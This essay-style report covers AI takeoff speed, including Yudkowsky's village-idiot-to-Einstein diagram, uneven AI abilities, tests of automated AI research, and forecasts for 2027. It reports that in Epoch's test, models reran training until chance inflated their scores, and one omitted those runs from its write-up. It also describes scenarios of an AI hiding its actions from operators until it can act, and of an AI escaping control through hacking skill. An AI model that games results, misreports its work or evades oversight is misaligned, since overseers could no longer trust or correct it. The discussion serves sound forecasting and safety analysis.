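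Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the admission. He had long considered the diagram the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being "super wrong" about how AI would develop, and thought they had failed to address it publicly for years. Adam Scholl, another participant, was puzzled. He understood the 2008 essay to argue that the familiar differences in intelligence between people reveal little about how much intelligence is possible, and he thought no language model had refuted that. Shlegeris replied that he had been sloppy and agreed with the essay on this point. He had taken Yudkowsky to be admitting an error about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to another.

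Yudkowsky then told him there was nothing to withdraw. He confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and said he hadn't thought either of them was discussing the vast range of intelligence above Einstein. His concession was therefore about speed, which the 2008 essay never stated but many readers inferred.

The bet he mentioned was evidently the one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In discussions that began in 2021, Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Yudkowsky won when two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. But he hadn't called it likely either, and the result was only about twice as probable on his view as on Christiano's. The bet also tested whether AI would get from ordinary schoolwork to the level of the best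 school students within four years, so the result isn't evidence that AI could make such a jump in weeks. It does show that people who expected gradual progress could badly underestimate its pace. A participant who reread part of the 2021 discussion judged Christiano "mildly better" on the rest of it, because Christiano had expected more revenue and investment before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability, though Yudkowsky had made few confident predictions.

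### Why AI stayed in the human range

The participants offered several explanations for the slow crossing, and some of them would leave the diagram intact.

One explanation was that language models make up for weak intelligence with enormous knowledge, having read so much, including so many worked solutions, that they can compete with people who think better. On this view, models move slowly through the human range because extra knowledge raises performance less than extra intelligence would, and small differences between brains might still separate fools from geniuses. The main evidence is that models need far more data than people do. A person takes in perhaps 200 million words or word fragments before adulthood, while models learn from trillions. A person also improves far more from a thousand games of chess than a program does.

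A sceptic replied that developers had hardly tried to make game programs learn from few games, since programs can play against themselves almost for free. The networks were also far smaller than a brain, and larger networks need less data. But size alone can't close the gap. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. If developers divide their computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term A/N^α equals β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the error. The data it needs would therefore fall by a factor of

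(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

This comes to about 8.5 with the values DeepMind measured for its Chinchilla model, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Estimates of the human advantage run from thousands to millions. So people learn in some way that present models don't, although the comparison leaves out the head start that evolution gave people. It is harder to say whether this makes the models unintelligent. The commenter who proposed the explanation wondered whether intelligence might simply be knowledge of how to solve problems, in which case there would be no difference between the two.

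Thane Ruthenis put more weight on the source of the training data. Ruthenis argued that language models quickly reached a roughly human level because they learned to imitate human text. Developers can collect ordinary people's writing from the internet, but no comparable stock of text would teach a model to think like a genius. Ruthenis therefore attributed the much slower progress that followed to the training method, not to a large gap in intelligence between stupid and smart people.

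Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, answered that the measurements showed no such slowdown. The length of the tasks that models could complete had kept growing smoothly, if anything a little faster, after imitation stopped being the main source of gains. Ruthenis replied that he meant that a model climbs from random output to a roughly human level in months, within a single training run, but each advance beyond that needs new ideas from human researchers. The old forecasts of a sudden takeoff assumed one process that would climb past the human level without stopping. A third participant noted that the two mostly agreed about the facts but were measuring suddenness over different spans of time.

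Later figures favour Greenblatt on the trend across models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, it had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, although the later tests used new and harder tasks. Good data for imitation may well have run short, but reinforcement learning took over before progress stalled.

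Ruthenis also doubted that language models were the kind of AI the diagram described. If they work differently from a human mind and lack something essential, the time they spend in the human range is little evidence of how fast a complete AGI would cross it. Another commenter proposed testing whether AI could do a whole job on its own as well as the worst people in that profession. In 2025 it seemed able to do this for tutoring and perhaps therapy, but not for many other jobs. The argument that language models don't count may be right, but anyone who makes it has to accept that incomplete minds can do a great deal of human work. That is a large departure from the original picture, because in the 2008 debate Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could show human-like skill in one field without a whole mind behind it.

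The remaining explanation was that the human range had been wide all along, as the slow progress of chess and Go programs had suggested before language models existed. A commenter who had defended a narrow range in the earlier discussion now called that a mistake and said that similar brains are almost no evidence of similar ability. But as AI Impacts had warned, the width of the range doesn't determine how fast AI crosses it.

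The diagram's defenders also argued that GPT-5 and Meta's weaker Llama 4 share a general design and differ by refinements, much as Yudkowsky said of Einstein and the village idiot. The parallel is fair, but it counts against a fast crossing from village idiot to Einstein. If companies still need years of work to find the refinements that separate a mediocre model from an excellent one, then a small difference in design can take a long time to cross.

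### Counting the months to 2026

One participant thought the 2025 verdict was premature. He argued that the best available model barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later AI had won Olympiad gold. If AI reached Einstein's level within another couple of years, he said, the diagram might look fairly accurate.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems that the LessWrong contributor had named as out of reach for ordinary people. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof of another Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November and was also found with AI.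 Riemann had proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

How long the crossing took depends on which model stands for the village idiot:

| Starting point | Months to Olympiad gold (July 2025) | Months to Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | Months to Riemann (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 28 | 42 | 44 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 14 | 28 | 30 |
| First version of o1 (September 2024) | 10 | 24 | 26 |

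All of these intervals are much longer than the most dramatic forecasts predicted. To explain a "hard takeoff", Alexander once imagined an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January that had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February and was building a ring around the sun. The proof came 44 months after GPT-4, which was already far smarter than a cow. Both proofs came more than two years after the deadline implied by the April 2023 comment.

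Yet the result is closer to a narrow human range than to a wide one. Alexander's 2016 FAQ has a narrow scale, with 30 points between the chimpanzee and the village idiot and 10 between the village idiot and Einstein, and a wide scale, with 30 and 140. If GPT-2 and GPT-4 stand for the chimpanzee and the village idiot, as the April 2023 comment proposed, the first step took 49 months. At that pace, AI would reach Einstein's level in July 2024 on the narrow scale, 16 months after GPT-4, and in 2042 on the wide scale, 19 years after it. In mathematics, AI took less than four years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. The comparison is rough, because the animal labels are loose and AI companies were spending far more by 2026 than in 2019, but it suggests that the confident verdict of 2025 was too harsh.

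The forty-four-month figure also comes from mathematics, AI's best subject, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that strength in one subject doesn't prove broad ability. Part of Einstein's achievement was seeing which question to ask, whereas Navier–Stokes and Riemann were already famous questions. Navier–Stokes also took ten thousand agents 88 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work in total, so it wasn't solved by one artificial Einstein. Some of the ideas may have been human too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. AI therefore took forty-four months to get from GPT-4 to the top of one field, and it hasn't yet reached the top of many others.

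Of the three claims that readers drew from the diagram, this record bears mainly on the one about speed. AI did not cross the human range in days or weeks, although it crossed the mathematical part faster than the gradualists' bets implied. Yudkowsky's forecast of "weeks or hours" is a separate matter because it concerned an AI that redesigns itself, and people still dispute whether that stage has begun. The similarity of human brains is a question for biology, and the record of language models can show only that it was a poor basis for predicting their progress. There is some room above the best human in mathematics, since AI has now proved things that no mathematician could prove for more than 150 years. The proofs don't show how much room there is or how quickly AI can move through it.

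## Whether uneven progress gives more or less warning

An invented example shows how jaggedness affects warning time. Suppose an AI is 2 human standard deviations above the average person in mathematics and 1 below in long-term planning, and both scores rise by 1 standard deviation a year. Planning reaches the human average after one year, when mathematics is at 3. If planning rises only half as fast, it takes two years to reach the average, and mathematics is then at 4. In general, if planning starts d below average and gains p a year while mathematics gains m, planning takes d/p years to reach the average, and mathematics rises by m·d/p in that time.

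When one skill lags behind a strong one, people therefore get a longer warning, but the AI is also more capable by the time it becomes fully general, as the "uneven skills" argument of 2018 implied. The extra time is useful only if people recognise the strong skill as a warning, the weak skill doesn't suddenly start improving faster, and people stay in control until it catches up. An AI that was superb at breaking into computers might escape control while it still planned worse than the average person, and the warning time would then end before the AI was fully general.

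### Gradual takeoff as Christiano and Davidson saw it

In a February 2018 essay, Paul Christiano argued that merely very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI and would already be changing the world. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the usual rate is 3% or so. Christiano argued that developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for that kind of usefulness, so he considered the leap from chimpanzees to humans a poor precedent. His reasoning did not depend on jaggedness.

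In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a forerunner with 95% of the technology can have less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% more slowly. He also expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of the time. He thought world output would grow at about its usual rate until an AI ended the world.

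Neither doubling has happened yet. Christiano could still be right, but his test is hard to reconcile with a takeoff in the next few years. If output first doubled within a single year in 2029, his test would require it to have already doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. With ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. The looser part of his claim has held up better, since AI was solving famous mathematical problems in 2026 while it was still weak at much else.

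Tom Davidson estimated how long a gradual takeoff would last in a 2023 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that the final level would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes almost six years at the lower rate and two at the higher. Assuming no sudden jumps, he gave odds of about 15% that takeoff would last under one year and 60% that it would last under five.

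Davidson thought takeoff might last more than five years, partly because AI progress could be jagged. AI could be much better suited to some tasks than to others, and so might automate 20% of them long before the rest. He pointed out that comparisons between chimpanzees and humans miss this possibility. But he also expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work. He guessed that by the time AI reached the 20% level, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3, or 1.8 on a more aggressive estimate.

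### What smooth progress can't rule out

Many people who expected a sudden takeoff thought it would begin when AI automated AI research, so Yudkowsky's concession about the human range leaves his "weeks or hours" forecast standing. While humans still do the research, believers in gradual and sudden takeoff can both expect steady progress, and observing it gives little reason to prefer either view. (It counts slightly against Yudkowsky's 2008 doubts about smooth progress beyond very smart humans.)

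Uneven progress could shorten the warning further if research is one of the skills AI becomes good at early. In the version of the invented example where planning gains half a point a year, suppose that after six months the AI becomes good enough at research to make every skill improve four times as fast. Planning then reaches the average after 10.5 months instead of 24, and mathematics is at 4 by then, as before. If the speed-up helps only mathematics, planning still takes 24 months, and mathematics reaches 8.5 in that time. The remaining warning therefore depends on whether automated research improves the lagging skills.

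The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a sudden speed-up could skip the small failures that would otherwise prompt people to act. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky described another way such failures might never happen. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, because its operators would catch it if it acted. One that can hide everything has reason to act, and it might arrive only hours later.

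People may also ignore warning signs that appear. Someone who has just watched a chatbot recommend walking to the car repair shop may find it hard to see a mathematical proof by an AI as a warning. Yudkowsky doubted that even dramatic events would produce the response that AI safety researchers imagine. He cited Covid, when rich countries with their own vaccines did not rush to build more factories. But companies put uneven systems to work early because their strengths are valuable, and this exposes their weaknesses while people can still correct them.

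### Surges or a broad rise

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, April 2026, revised July 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, tests whether AI's abilities arrive suddenly. It contrasts two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at certain tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves across a wide range of tasks at once.

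The researchers took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, keeping only those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They had 41 models answer realistic examples of these tasks, and workers with relevant experience gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of answers were rated that highly. Only 27% received a 9, which meant that the work was better than an average worker's.

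To see how success depends on the length of a task, the researchers fitted the equation

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + β · log₁₀ T,

where P is the chance of success, T is the time a person would need, and α and β are constants. If β is close to zero, AI does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, and a better model improves all of them together. If β is strongly negative, AI succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, and each better model moves the boundary. Mertens and colleagues found a β of −0.27 for their occupational tasks. When they applied the same method to METR's 2025 data on software and research tasks, they got −1.08.

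Task length was doubling every 2.7 months in the occupational data and every 3.6 months on METR's newer tasks. The table combines these doubling times with the two slopes. The METR column is approximate because its slope and doubling time come from different sets of tasks.

| | Occupational tasks | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| β | −0.27 | −1.08 |
| Success on a task ten times as long as one with 60% success | 53% | 34% |
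| Time for task length to double | 2.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Success a year later on a task with 50% success now | 59% | 75% |

The length of tasks that models can complete doubles faster in the occupational data, but their chance of success on any given task rises more slowly. When length hardly affects success, a small improvement lets models match their old success rate on much longer tasks. A short doubling time is therefore not evidence that workers will face a sudden change.

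METR's curve is also less regular than a single slope suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend seems more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths could still be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

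The occupational results suggest that there will be more warning. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to more than 70%. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks they studied by 2030, which would give governments several years to prepare. They do not base this projection on jaggedness, and the models they tested performed fairly evenly across occupations, with average success ranging from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

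But the study's design removed much of what makes AI uneven. Every task came with all the information it required, so Toner's point about missing context hardly applies. The models had to answer in at most 700 words and were not asked to edit files or consult other people. MIT FutureTech noted in its announcement of the study, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The data also stop in 2025, and the projection extends the existing pace without modelling a feedback loop in AI research. Mertens and colleagues called even that pace a particularly fast scenario, because growth in computing power might slow.

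### Where research stands

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models still fell well short on tasks that take judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

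The research group Epoch AI tested AI systems on a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a new way to train a model after its initial training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that researchers had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper on that method or had access to the internet, and each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

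Fable 5 produced no improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar running times. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and both noted in their records that this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up. A researcher would have to check all such work by hand, which would reduce the time AI saves.

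Coming up with ideas was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models failed to match the human paper even though they had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they called progress "exceptionally fast". Their conclusion is based on a direct test of one kind of project, not on any general claim about jaggedness.

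Ordinary work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch gave six models, including the two that led its general index of ability, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's tests with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. This is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of a researcher's job, but the length of real tasks AI can complete could be 33 times shorter and still double every few months. Naam's evidence on growth is therefore more important. OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly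 between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

### Forecasts from the speed of research

In November 2026, evidence of a speed-up came from inside Anthropic. METR's investigators estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, reports that the investigators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

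Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. Suppose these normally contribute c and s to yearly growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms must contribute 2(c + s) − c, which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. Cotra estimated this factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. If experiments depend equally on labour and computing power, labour must increase by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her final guess was about 10, while Anthropic's staff informally reported 12.

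A tenfold gain is possible even if AI has poor judgement, provided that people supply the judgement and it takes them little time. If a fraction f of research work still needs a person working at the old speed, AI can't multiply researchers' output by more than 1/f, however fast it does the rest. A tenfold gain therefore requires that such work made up no more than a tenth of the original job. If it made up a full tenth, AI would have to take over some of it for the gain to exceed ten. Jaggedness therefore allows a large early speed-up but limits further gains until AI improves at the work people still do.

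The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects little delay from such limits. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) imagined AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, close to Davidson's aggressive guess of 1.8. The update then forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

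| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's judgement about what research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, given a speed-up of 1.7 now | February 2027 |

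All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give odds of 35% to 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The methods in the table extend trends in the ability and usefulness of AI researchers, and none of them relies on jaggedness. Most don't model the further speed-up that automation would bring. The first method concerns judgement, the skill that looked weak in the tests by METR and Epoch, but it assumes that judgement will keep improving at its recent rate, so the dates are too early if judgement improves more slowly.

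These forecasters' record shows how little notice a smooth trend can give. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts only slightly. Even in the most aggressive version of their model at the time, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November was less than 4%. METR's estimate later put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. People who studied the question full time had changed their minds in under three months, based on evidence from one company that most of them couldn't see.

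The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that uneven progress gives workers more warning than it gives people preparing for superintelligence. Most jobs depend on several skills, and the ones AI is weaker at delay full automation. AI research needs those skills too, but people can supply them for a while as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Epoch plans to expand and repeat its test. If a future model matches a human invention it has never seen, and reports its results honestly, one of the main obstacles to automated research will have weakened.
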